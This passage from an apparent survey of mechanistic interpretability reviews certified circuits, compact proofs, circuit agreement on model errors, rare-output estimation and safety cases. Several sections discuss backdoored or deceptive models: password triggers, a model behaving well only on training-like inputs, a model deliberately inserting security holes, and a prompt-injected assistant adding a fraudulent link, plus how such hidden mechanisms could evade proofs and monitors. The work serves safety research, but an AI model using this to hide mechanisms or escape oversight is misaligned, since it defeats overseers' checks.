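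Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove that the result of a circuit search is stable. Their certified radius counts changes to the dataset used for the search: inserting, deleting or replacing a prompt each counts as one edit. The method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt independently with probability $p$, and run the search on the remaining prompts.
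2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each edge.
3. Certify an edge as part of the circuit if its probability of selection is above a threshold $\tau$, and as outside it if the probability is below $1-\tau$. A statistical test limits the chance of any false certification to 0.1%.
4. Abstain on all other edges and leave them out.

The radius follows from a short argument. Suppose that a second dataset differs from the original by $r$ edits. Whenever the random deletions remove all the edited prompts, the same prompts remain in both datasets and the search returns the same circuit. This happens with probability $p^r$, so an edge's probability of selection can change by at most $1-p^r$. If it starts above $\tau$, it cannot fall below one half as long as $\tau - (1-p^r) \ge \tfrac12$, which gives

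$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$, the radius is 9, so the majority decision on every certified edge is the same for every dataset within nine edits of the original.

Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the certified circuit itself does not change, but they prove only that the majority decision stays the same. An edge's probability of selection could drop from 91% to about 54% after nine edits. A majority would still select the edge, but a new run with the same threshold would abstain on it.

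They tested the method on GPT-2 small, using the gradient-based search EAP-IG and 100 prompts per task. The table shows the share of the model's edges at which each kind of circuit reached 100% accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% | 9 edits |
| Harder IOI | 20% | 12.5% | 42 edits |
| Later end year for a war | 4% | 1.0% | 50 edits |

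On the harder IOI task with added distracting clauses, certified circuits were right 91% of the time, ordinary circuits 85% and the full model 79%. The certified circuits were more accurate than the model, so they did not match its behaviour. The comparison also favours certification, because Anani and colleagues reported the best of nine settings of $\tau$ and $p$ for each task. Even so, certification removed more than half of the edges from the IOI circuit without losing accuracy, which suggests that many of the original choices depended on the sample. The method also takes fairly little compute. In a test on an image classifier, 1,000 repetitions took only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search, because they reused the scores of individual inputs.

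The large radii are less impressive than they look because they required deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt out of 100 on average and none in about 37% of samples. The votes therefore come mostly from circuits based on one or two prompts, or on none. A certificate of stability also does not show that the circuit is faithful, since a search that ignored its data and always returned the same edges would be perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues measured faithfulness separately.

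It also doesn't cover the analyst's other choices, such as the metric. In Mahale's study, the metric mattered much more than the sample of prompts. Two analysts who used different metrics could each have a certified circuit and still disagree.

### Every prompt on a fixed list

After sparse circuits kept failing on new prompts, Somani modified a model until a small circuit could be proved correct on a fixed list. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The starting point was a model of GPT-2 small's size whose attention and MLPs already used piecewise-linear functions. Somani then made these changes:

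1. Train the model further while removing layer normalisation, which verifiers handle badly.
2. Replace the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that select positions from the tokens and their order.
3. Freeze every other parameter, and adjust only what the two program heads read and write.
4. Search for a circuit again.

The result had three edges, running from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to one program head, and from that head to the logits. Let $D$ be the list of 1,280 prompts, and let the circuit's choice be whichever quotation mark gets the higher logit. Somani proved four properties:

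| Property | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | For every prompt in $D$, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program. |
| Invariance | For every pair of prompts in $D$ that differ only in irrelevant content, the choice is the same. |
| Edge necessity | For every edge, there is a prompt in $D$ on which deleting that edge changes the choice. |
| Robustness | For every prompt in $D$, the choice stays the same if each entry of the final residual stream changes by at most 0.01. |

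The circuit must match the model exactly, but only in the choice between two tokens. Its probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary could be entirely different from the model's.

For robustness, the model's design makes the calculation simple. Suppose the correct mark leads by a margin $m$, and the two marks have unembedding vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$. Changing every entry of the residual stream by at most $\varepsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $\varepsilon \lVert u_1-u_2\rVert_1$, so the choice is safe for every $\varepsilon$ below

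$$\rho = \frac{m}{\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert_1}.$$

The smallest such radius on the list was 0.015. The whole proof took 67 seconds in exact arithmetic.

Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare its choices with the model's. The proof adds exact arithmetic, which excludes rounding errors, and covers a continuous range of changes at the final layer. It does not cover prompts outside the list, and the solver found one, a short synthetic input, on which the claim fails.

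The proof also covers only the modified model, where it identifies one circuit sufficient for the behaviour. It does not show that the original model contained a three-edge circuit, or that the modified model depends on this one alone. When Somani disabled both program heads, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. It had done the same when the original heads were disabled, so another route to the correct answer existed before the modifications. If the behaviour were harmful, disabling the verified head would therefore leave most of it in place.

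### Accuracy over all possible inputs

A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with less computation than running every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the method on one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP. The models receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. With $D$ for the uniform distribution over all $64^4$ sequences (about 16.8 million), the theorem has the form

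$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[M(x) \text{ is correct}\big] \ge b .$$

Here the tolerance is $1-b$, the share of inputs on which the model may be wrong. The proof compares the model's output with the right answer and uses the circuit to shorten the calculation.

Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. This explanation reduces the number of cases to check. For example, they proved that if such a model is correct on certain related sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it is also correct on the original sequence. For parts of the model that the explanation does not cover, they assume worst-case values. They call this pessimal ablation, in contrast to replacing a component with its average.

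They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. The table shows average results for four strategies.

| Strategy | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the model into its three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that larger numbers get more attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |

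Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were generally tighter when the explanation matched the model more closely. The quality of a bound can therefore be used to judge the explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is accumulated error. Suppose that an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which raises or lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.01. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, so a lead of 0.5 is almost always safe. But a proof must allow for all 100 effects lowering the lead, which gives a total of 1, so it cannot guarantee that the answer is correct. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than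 the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate.

Even a high accuracy bound may not rule out a hidden mechanism. A bound of 95.3% allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and an attacker who had planted a trigger would need only one of these. The proof need not identify which sequences the model actually gets wrong.

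Later work extended compact proofs to networks with nonlinear layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a small transformer that adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59. To score a possible answer $c$, its MLP approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

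for a few frequencies $k$. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, so the analyst can bound the MLP's error with standard results about numerical integration, without running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The bound limits the error in the MLP's output and not the error rate of the model. It counts as informative if the proven error is smaller than the typical size of the integral, which is a modest standard.

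Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. The networks had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects, and two earlier studies had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues converted an explanation into a bound as follows:

1. Use the explanation to construct an idealised version of the network.
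2. For each input, calculate the correct answer's lead in the idealised version.
3. Bound how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input as correct only if the lead is larger than that difference.

A false explanation produces an idealised version far from the real network, which lowers the bound but cannot make it untrue. The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks, and calculating it was three times faster than running the network on every input. Wu and colleagues could not get an informative bound from the earlier explanations alone. These results are better evidence for their account than another faithfulness score would be, although a poor bound may mean only that an explanation is incomplete.

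### The value of a known boundary

The case for proofs is clearest for rare failures. If a circuit matches a model on 1,280 randomly chosen prompts, an analyst can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.23% of prompts from the same source. But a failure triggered by one prompt in a billion would almost certainly not appear in the sample. A proof that the circuit matches the model on every prompt in a set rules out such a failure anywhere in that set, even if nobody knew to look for it.

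In the earlier example of an assistant that follows hidden instructions in web pages, an analyst could define a set of versions of one page, each with a different ten-token instruction inserted at the same place. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the set of all such versions has about $10^{47}$ members, which is too many to test but easy to specify. A proof over this set would not cover an eleven-token instruction, but readers would know that from the set's definition. An average over sampled pages has no such boundary, so readers have to judge which other pages it applies to.

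A proof also reduces how much a reader has to trust the analyst. A regulator could run Wu and colleagues' checking program without accepting the proposed explanation, because the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong. The regulator would still have to decide whether the proven property is the one that matters.

None of these methods comes close to proving that a circuit matches a current language model. The verifiers that Hadad and colleagues used handle small image classifiers, and the compact proofs cover networks with one layer of attention or one hidden layer. Anani and colleagues' method should work with larger models, but it certifies that a search is stable, not that the circuit matches the model. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) list four open problems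 for scaling compact proofs: noise, computation that grows exponentially with the number of layers, writing the proofs automatically, and interpreting the models automatically. Better AI systems could help with the last two, but only where a short proof exists.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of how errors typically combine. This could give useful bounds for larger models, because random errors usually cancel to a large extent. But someone who hides a mechanism can arrange for its effects to add up, so an estimate that assumes typical behaviour could miss the case a safety analyst wants to rule out.

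## Predicting errors and misbehaviour from a circuit

No proof yet covers a current language model, so analysts have to use circuits tested on samples to predict how one will fail. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They consider the field far from most of its goals. Analysts can read the skip-trigram errors of one-layer models off the weights, a rare case of knowing the mechanism before seeing the failure. In larger models, the easiest failures to study are the mistakes a model already makes on the task its circuit is supposed to explain.

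### Agreement on right and wrong answers

GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that explains how the model chooses between the two names should go wrong on the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately for the model's correct answers and its errors. With $\hat y_M(x)$ and $\hat y_C(x)$ for the answers that the model and the circuit choose from a fixed list of candidates, and $y(x)$ for the correct answer, the two measures are

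$$A_{\mathrm{ok}} = \Pr\big[\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y\big], \qquad A_{\mathrm{err}} = \Pr\big[\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y\big].$$

To agree on an error, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the model.

The table shows results for the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues and for circuits found by three automatic searches, all under mean ablation. The last column covers only correct answers for which the model's margin was as narrow as it was for its errors.

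| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness $F$ | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors | Agreement on narrow correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% |

All four circuits reproduce fewer than half of the model's errors, even the EAP-IG circuit, which keeps a fifth of the graph. Choosing a name at random would reproduce half. The objective of the three automatic searches was to match the model's probabilities, whether or not the model was right, so it did not favour correct answers.

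An overall average hides the problem because errors are rare. For the circuit found by hand, the two figures combine to

$$0.99116 \times 99.5\% + 0.00884 \times 15.2\% \approx 98.8\%.$$

On IOI, the circuits lean systematically towards the correct name and seem to lack whatever pushes the full model towards the wrong one. If they reversed errors only because errors tend to be narrow, and so easily reversed by any small disturbance, they would reverse narrow correct answers about as often as narrow errors. They keep 82–95% of the narrow correct answers.

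Results on other tasks are more mixed. In one of these, Docstring, a four-layer attention-only model predicts the next argument in the documentation of a Python function from 14 candidates. The model is wrong on 35% of the prompts. Under mean ablation, a circuit found by hand reproduced 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. Resampling reduced this gap from 41 to 8 percentage points, but mainly because the share of correct answers reproduced fell to 47.2%. An EAP-IG circuit reproduced more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

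Zhang and colleagues also tested larger models on science questions and subtraction from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. In Gemma-2 2B, a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers to hard science questions but only 54.4% of its errors. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find this circuit, so their rarity can't fully explain the gap. Narrow margins between answers explain more here than on IOI. A circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the correct answers to the same questions, but only 46.7% of those the model chose by a narrow margin, which is lower than the 54.9% it reproduced for errors. For Gemma on easier questions, gaps of 15–21 points remained at several circuit sizes even when only narrow correct answers were counted.

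Giving errors more weight during the search makes a circuit match more of the model's errors but fewer of its correct answers. When errors received half of the weight in an ACDC search on IOI, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the model's usual error rate, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts and lose about 7,600 correct answers. Using replacement values from prompts on which the model was wrong also raised agreement on errors. Adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name worked at least as well, although this only makes a circuit err more often and does not explain any particular error.

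### What the IOI circuit leaves out

Restoring missing parts of the circuit worked better. Zhang and colleagues started from the circuit found by hand, in which each head is active at one position, and searched 3,574 other combinations of a head and a position. They added those that helped reproduce the model's errors and did little harm to correct answers. The 63 additions more than tripled the size of the circuit. They then tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The last column of the table shows a trivial rule for comparison.

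| | Original circuit | With 63 additions | Always choose the correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's 25,775 correct answers reproduced | 25,605 (99.3%) | 25,499 (98.9%) | 25,775 (100%) |
| Model's 225 errors reproduced | 32 (14.2%) | 169 (75.1%) | 0 |
| Overall agreement | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Prompts on which it chooses the wrong name | 202 | 445 | 0 |

Measured by overall agreement with the model, both circuits are worse than a rule that contains no information about the model, and the 63 additions make almost no difference. The last row shows that a similar error rate can also be misleading. The original circuit makes 202 errors and the model makes 225, but only 32 prompts produce errors in both. The extended circuit predicts three quarters of the model's errors, but it also predicts 276 that the model doesn't make. Only 38% of its predicted errors are real, although this is far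 better than the 0.9% expected from guessing.

The choice of additions mattered. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced 17–41% of the errors. A constant added in favour of the repeated name, and sized to lose the same number of correct answers, reproduced 20%. The extended circuit also did better than the original under resampling, a rule the search had not used. On another 5,200 prompts, it lost 0.85 points of agreement on correct answers, more than the half-point limit used to select it.

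Much of the missing computation concerns the object in the sentence. For "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly answers "Courtney". The added heads carry information from "bone", which changes how the inhibition heads process the repeated name. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced only the object's information with that of "snack", 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors disappeared. In 68 of these cases, the error came back when they held the inhibition heads' outputs fixed, so the effect passes through those heads. Zhang and colleagues did not identify which property of the object matters.

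Wang and colleagues described IOI as a task about names, and their mean ablation averaged over other words. The errors show that the model also uses words that the task definition treats as irrelevant. In a safety analysis, a circuit for refusing harmful requests might similarly leave out the parts of the model that respond to the user's stated profession or the prompt's format, if the circuit was found on prompts that vary only the request. An attacker could then exploit those parts.

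### The worst prompts

One way to find a circuit's weaknesses is to examine the full model's errors. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, instead looked for the prompts on which a circuit and its model differ most, whether or not the model is right. For each of three published circuits, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all million pairs.

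| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.2 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Docstring | 3.9 | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| Later end year for a war | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

A divergence of 5.2 means that the circuit typically gives the model's likely tokens about 170 times less probability than the model does. A divergence of 14.6 means a factor of more than two million.

The IOI circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but active in romantic ones. Their data had only eight objects, so the circuit may also fail on others. This finding and the result with "bone" and "snack" come from different methods, and both are evidence that the circuit doesn't fully account for the object.

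Some of the failures may come from the test rather than the circuit. The clean and corrupted prompts were unrelated, so the replaced activations could bring in a new object or place as well as new names. Seven of the ten worst Docstring pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which contained an argument called "file". On these pairs, the circuit tended to predict "file", although the clean prompt never mentioned it. By contrast, the circuit for end years had the same most likely answer as the model even on its ten worst pairs.

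A sample can also give a guarantee about bad cases. If an analyst draws 1,049 independent pairs, then with 95% confidence the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Bounding the true 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a narrower margin takes 31,236 pairs. No sample size gives a similar bound on the maximum, because the sample may miss the worst prompt.

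*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability should help developers anticipate failures, for example by generating sets of difficult inputs, and that its claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The IOI results suggest that an analyst could build such a set by keeping the names fixed, varying the objects, and recording, before running the model, which sentences they expect it to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues traced errors they had already observed, so their study does not include such predictions.

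### Forecasting behaviour on a new kind of input

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses changes in a circuit as a warning sign. If a model applies one general method to a task, the same edges should matter on every part of it. For each part $s$, Sun measures the importance of every edge $e$ as the average change in the loss $L$ when the edge is ablated,

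$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[L(M_{\setminus e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big],$$

and then compares the rankings of the edges on different parts. The circuit is stable if the average rank correlation is high.

Sun divided addition problems for Gemma-2 2B into 64 groups by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. The edge rankings differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second, although the order does not affect the sum. Accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20%. In a second experiment, phi-1.5 evaluated expressions made only of "True", "False" and "not". Adding parentheses, which cannot change the answer in such expressions, changed the edge ranking and reduced accuracy by 40%.

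These results link circuits to generalisation, but they are weak evidence that circuits can forecast failures. Measuring the importance of edges on a group of problems requires running the model on them, and those runs would directly show how often it is right. A change in the circuit also does not always indicate a problem. When the expressions also contained "and", the ranking again changed with the parentheses, but accuracy held up. Sun considers this change appropriate because parentheses can alter the value of such expressions. An analyst therefore has to know in advance which changes of input should matter, and nobody knows this for an unknown misbehaviour.

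In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made forecasts without using the new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore reach perfect accuracy on this data by checking the nesting or by only counting. The two rules give different answers for strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but incorrect nesting.

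In some models, at least one head's attention on ordinary strings distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues found that attention patterns on familiar data also helped predict behaviour on unfamiliar data in 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions.

Ablating the attention patterns by making them all uniform reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but had large effects on the new strings. The correlation between the two effects across models was only 0.24. In models with one type of nesting-related head, the ablation made the model follow the nesting rule less, as expected. In models with another type, it made the model follow the rule more, so these heads were reducing rule-following even though their presence predicted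 it. Li and colleagues suggest that backups may compensate for the ablation on familiar data, as in the self-repair of the IOI circuit, and fail on unfamiliar data.

Some one-layer models also called any new string correct if it began with an opening parenthesis. This shortcut would have given wrong answers on ordinary strings, so the models could not have used it there. Li and colleagues believe the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, a faithful circuit for ordinary strings could omit the mechanism that determines the models' answers on new ones.

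The forecasts relied on comparing many models whose behaviour on the new strings was known. A developer with a single large model has no such set to compare. The correlation also depends on how the models were trained, and a head that predicts good behaviour across ordinary training runs might not predict it in a model that someone has tampered with.

The strongest positive evidence comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt was correct, without knowing the correct answer. Their best method works as follows:

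1. On familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, use distributed alignment search to find the activations that carry a key variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and save its answer and the value of that variable.
3. Insert the value into runs on many of the familiar prompts.
4. If these runs tend to give the saved answer, predict that the answer is correct.

The reasoning is that a correct answer should come from the usual mechanism, so an answer that depends on something else in the prompt is suspect. Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including IOI with names from other languages and a price comparison with a different currency sign. On unfamiliar prompts, it improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, the probability of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The earlier methods used the model's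 confidence or probes trained without knowledge of the mechanism.

Knowing the mechanism helps to catch errors, but this is closer to monitoring than to forecasting because the analyst has to run the model on the prompt first. The method can flag an answer as unreliable, but it does not show in advance which kinds of prompts will cause errors. It detects departures from a known good mechanism, which works for tasks with a correct answer but may miss deliberate misbehaviour. For example, a model that deliberately inserts a security hole may still use its usual mechanism for writing code.

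### Comparison with reading the transcript

Models make more varied mistakes in everyday use than in these tasks. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to collect such mistakes and test their causes. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program because of the parameter names in its function `randomNum(max, min)`. It gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`.

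AI agents had to predict, with or without a tool that reads activations, whether an edit would change the behaviour, and their predictions were checked against the results of these experiments. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed it by at most 15. Agents with a tool could make up to five calls to a model trained to answer questions about activations, a model that describes activations in words, or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The tools did not improve predictions over the transcript alone for either target model or any of the three families of AI agent. For edits that did have an effect, the descriptions in words explicitly included the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

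CHIVE did not test circuits, so its null result doesn't show that they are useless for prediction. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result does show that a convincing description of a model's internal state can add nothing to what a careful reader of the transcript already knows, and no comparable test has shown that circuits do better.

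The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a particular behaviour, similar to the model with a hidden goal in Anthropic's case study, but such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces. On the other hand, most behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated misbehaviour may have clearer internal representations. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They also point out that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on its models, lack a comparison with someone who has only read the transcript.

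In a similar test of circuits, the analyst would have to settle on the circuit before anyone chose the edits, and the predictor could consult the circuit but not run or intervene on the model. A circuit that gave the predictor no advantage might still explain the original behaviour, but it would have no demonstrated value for prediction.

### Failures too rare to sample

All of these tests need examples of failure, and the most dangerous failures may be too rare to provide any. Suppose that a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. The probability that 10,000 random test prompts include no failure is

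$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99.$$

The test would find no failures about 99% of the time. An analyst would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A service handling 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 failures daily.

A circuit found on the 10,000 prompts can miss behaviour that appears only on other prompts, as can a circuit for writing secure code found only on 2023 prompts. The IOI errors that circuits miss are common by comparison. They occur on about one prompt in 115, and the data that Zhang and colleagues used for the automatic searches included 135 of them.

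Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied whether an analyst can estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for the model to produce one. Given a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an unwanted token $t$, the task is to estimate $\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[M(x)=t]$, where $M(x)$ is the token with the highest logit. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to learn the true values, but allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs.

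Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, in which the failure is more common, and corrects for the difference. If $p$ is the original distribution,

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Suppose the model fails whenever the prompt contains a particular word, which has a probability of one in a million. If $q$ includes this word in one of ten prompts and is otherwise the same, 10,000 samples contain about 1,000 failures. Each counts as $10^{-5}$ of a failure, so the estimate is $1{,}000 \times 10^{-5} / 10{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, which is correct. To construct $q$, Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that raise the unwanted logit. The method therefore searches for failures, and its estimate is zero if it finds none.

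Wu and Hilton's alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the model's activations and doesn't need to find a failure. Suppose the model produces the unwanted token only if two independent parts of the final activation are both unusually large, and each is that large in about one run in 1,000. In 10,000 runs, about ten will have a large first part and about ten a large second part, but probably none will have both. The analyst can combine the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. This gives about 100 million artificial activations, of which about 100 produce the token, so the estimate is again one in a million.

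QLD's estimate is wrong if the two parts are not independent. If they never occur together, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is still one in a million. QLD also requires each part to appear on its own in the runs. A detector for a secret password would probably stay inactive in all 65,536 runs, so QLD would have nothing to recombine.

Importance sampling gave better estimates than QLD, and both did better than naive sampling. But Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before comparing them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an analyst would not have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

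Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that estimates the probability of a failure in stages. It scores each simulated activation by the unwanted token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the unwanted token reaches the top when the score reaches zero. The method keeps the activations with the highest scores, generates new ones near them, and repeats. If one in ten passes each stage, six stages correspond to a probability of $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The new activations come from a fitted distribution rather than real prompts, so the estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor.

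The best method depends on how much overestimates and underestimates matter. When they counted about equally, the staged method beat QLD in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. An analyst checking for catastrophic behaviour would usually prefer an overestimate to a false zero, but can't use a method that raises too many alarms to tell which models need attention.

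These experiments cover single tokens, tiny models and inputs made of independently drawn tokens, so they are still far from the misbehaviour that concerns developers. Parulekar and Liu describe closer work in which Angell and colleagues steer a model's activations to produce harmful answers more often, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would give such an answer to the same prompt.

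### What a circuit would have to add

None of the estimates above uses a circuit. QLD and the staged method use only the model's final activations, which combine the effects of all the earlier steps. A circuit could improve such estimates by showing which components must act together to cause a failure. If a harmful output requires one component that generates it and another that allows it through, the analyst could measure how often each is active, check whether they are independent, and estimate how often both are active together. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a language model.

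To support such an estimate, a circuit would have to contain both the components that cause failures and those that prevent them, which is why agreement with the model on errors matters. It would also need a rule for which inputs activate each component. For example, "these heads inhibit the repeated name" is not enough to predict errors on IOI if the heads also respond to the object. Circuits for ordinary behaviour usually lack these components and rules. Even with them, the analyst would have to estimate how often the conditions for failure occur in a stated distribution of inputs.

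Choosing the input distribution is especially difficult when a model may have a hidden trigger. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that behaves well only when its inputs appear to come from training. They suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, and checking whether the estimated probability of a catastrophic action is above zero. The definition of catastrophe would have to exclude anything the model could do by accident. The check also requires a method that can distinguish an extremely small probability from zero, which QLD and importance sampling cannot do reliably even for single tokens.

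A small probability of misbehaviour also does not protect against someone who can choose the input. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a password of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A random sequence of ten tokens matches the password with a probability of about $10^{-47}$. That estimate would be accurate for random inputs, but someone who knows the password can trigger the misbehaviour every time.

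## What a safety case can claim from a circuit

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a model misbehaves only after it sees a secret password, its failure rate on random inputs could support a safety case for ordinary use, but not one that has to cover attackers. Evidence from circuits also has to match the claim, because an experiment that is good evidence for a modest claim can be nearly worthless for a stronger one.

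### Four claims of increasing strength

Take again the assistant that follows a hidden instruction in a web page and adds a fraudulent link to its summary. Suppose an analyst has found a circuit in which one attention head carries information from the instruction to the answer. The analyst could use it to support any of four claims:

| Claim | Inputs covered | Evidence needed | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
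| This head contributed to this output | One prompt | An intervention on the head in the original model, with a control | Other components may have contributed as much |
| This mechanism explains the behaviour on this distribution | Prompts like those the analyst sampled | Faithfulness and completeness on fresh samples, tests of what each part represents, repeated searches | Backups and rival circuits |
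| The model will act this way on new inputs | A new kind of prompt | Predictions recorded before the model runs, compared with predictions made without the circuit | Few studies make such predictions |
| No mechanism for the misbehaviour exists | Every input the model could receive | A proof, or a search that covers the whole model and reliably finds such mechanisms | Unexamined parts, and mechanisms that stay inactive during the search |

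To test the claim about one output, the analyst can replace the head's activation with its activation on a page that differs only in the instruction. If the link disappears, but remains when other heads are patched the same way, the head contributed. Many other heads may have contributed too, so the claim is a weak basis for a repair. An attribution graph without such an intervention is weaker evidence, because its features belong to a replacement model.

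"Explains" is a stronger word than "contributed", because it implies that nothing important is missing. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit can be sufficient on the test prompts and still leave out edge cases, redundant pathways or context-dependent variations. They recommend treating even a carefully tested mechanism as only the best explanation so far. For example, Wu and colleagues found that two published explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of objects were incomplete, and replaced them with a broader one. A safety case should also state how often repeated searches led to the same conclusion, since 73% of pairs of plausible analyses disagreed in Mahale's study of IOI.

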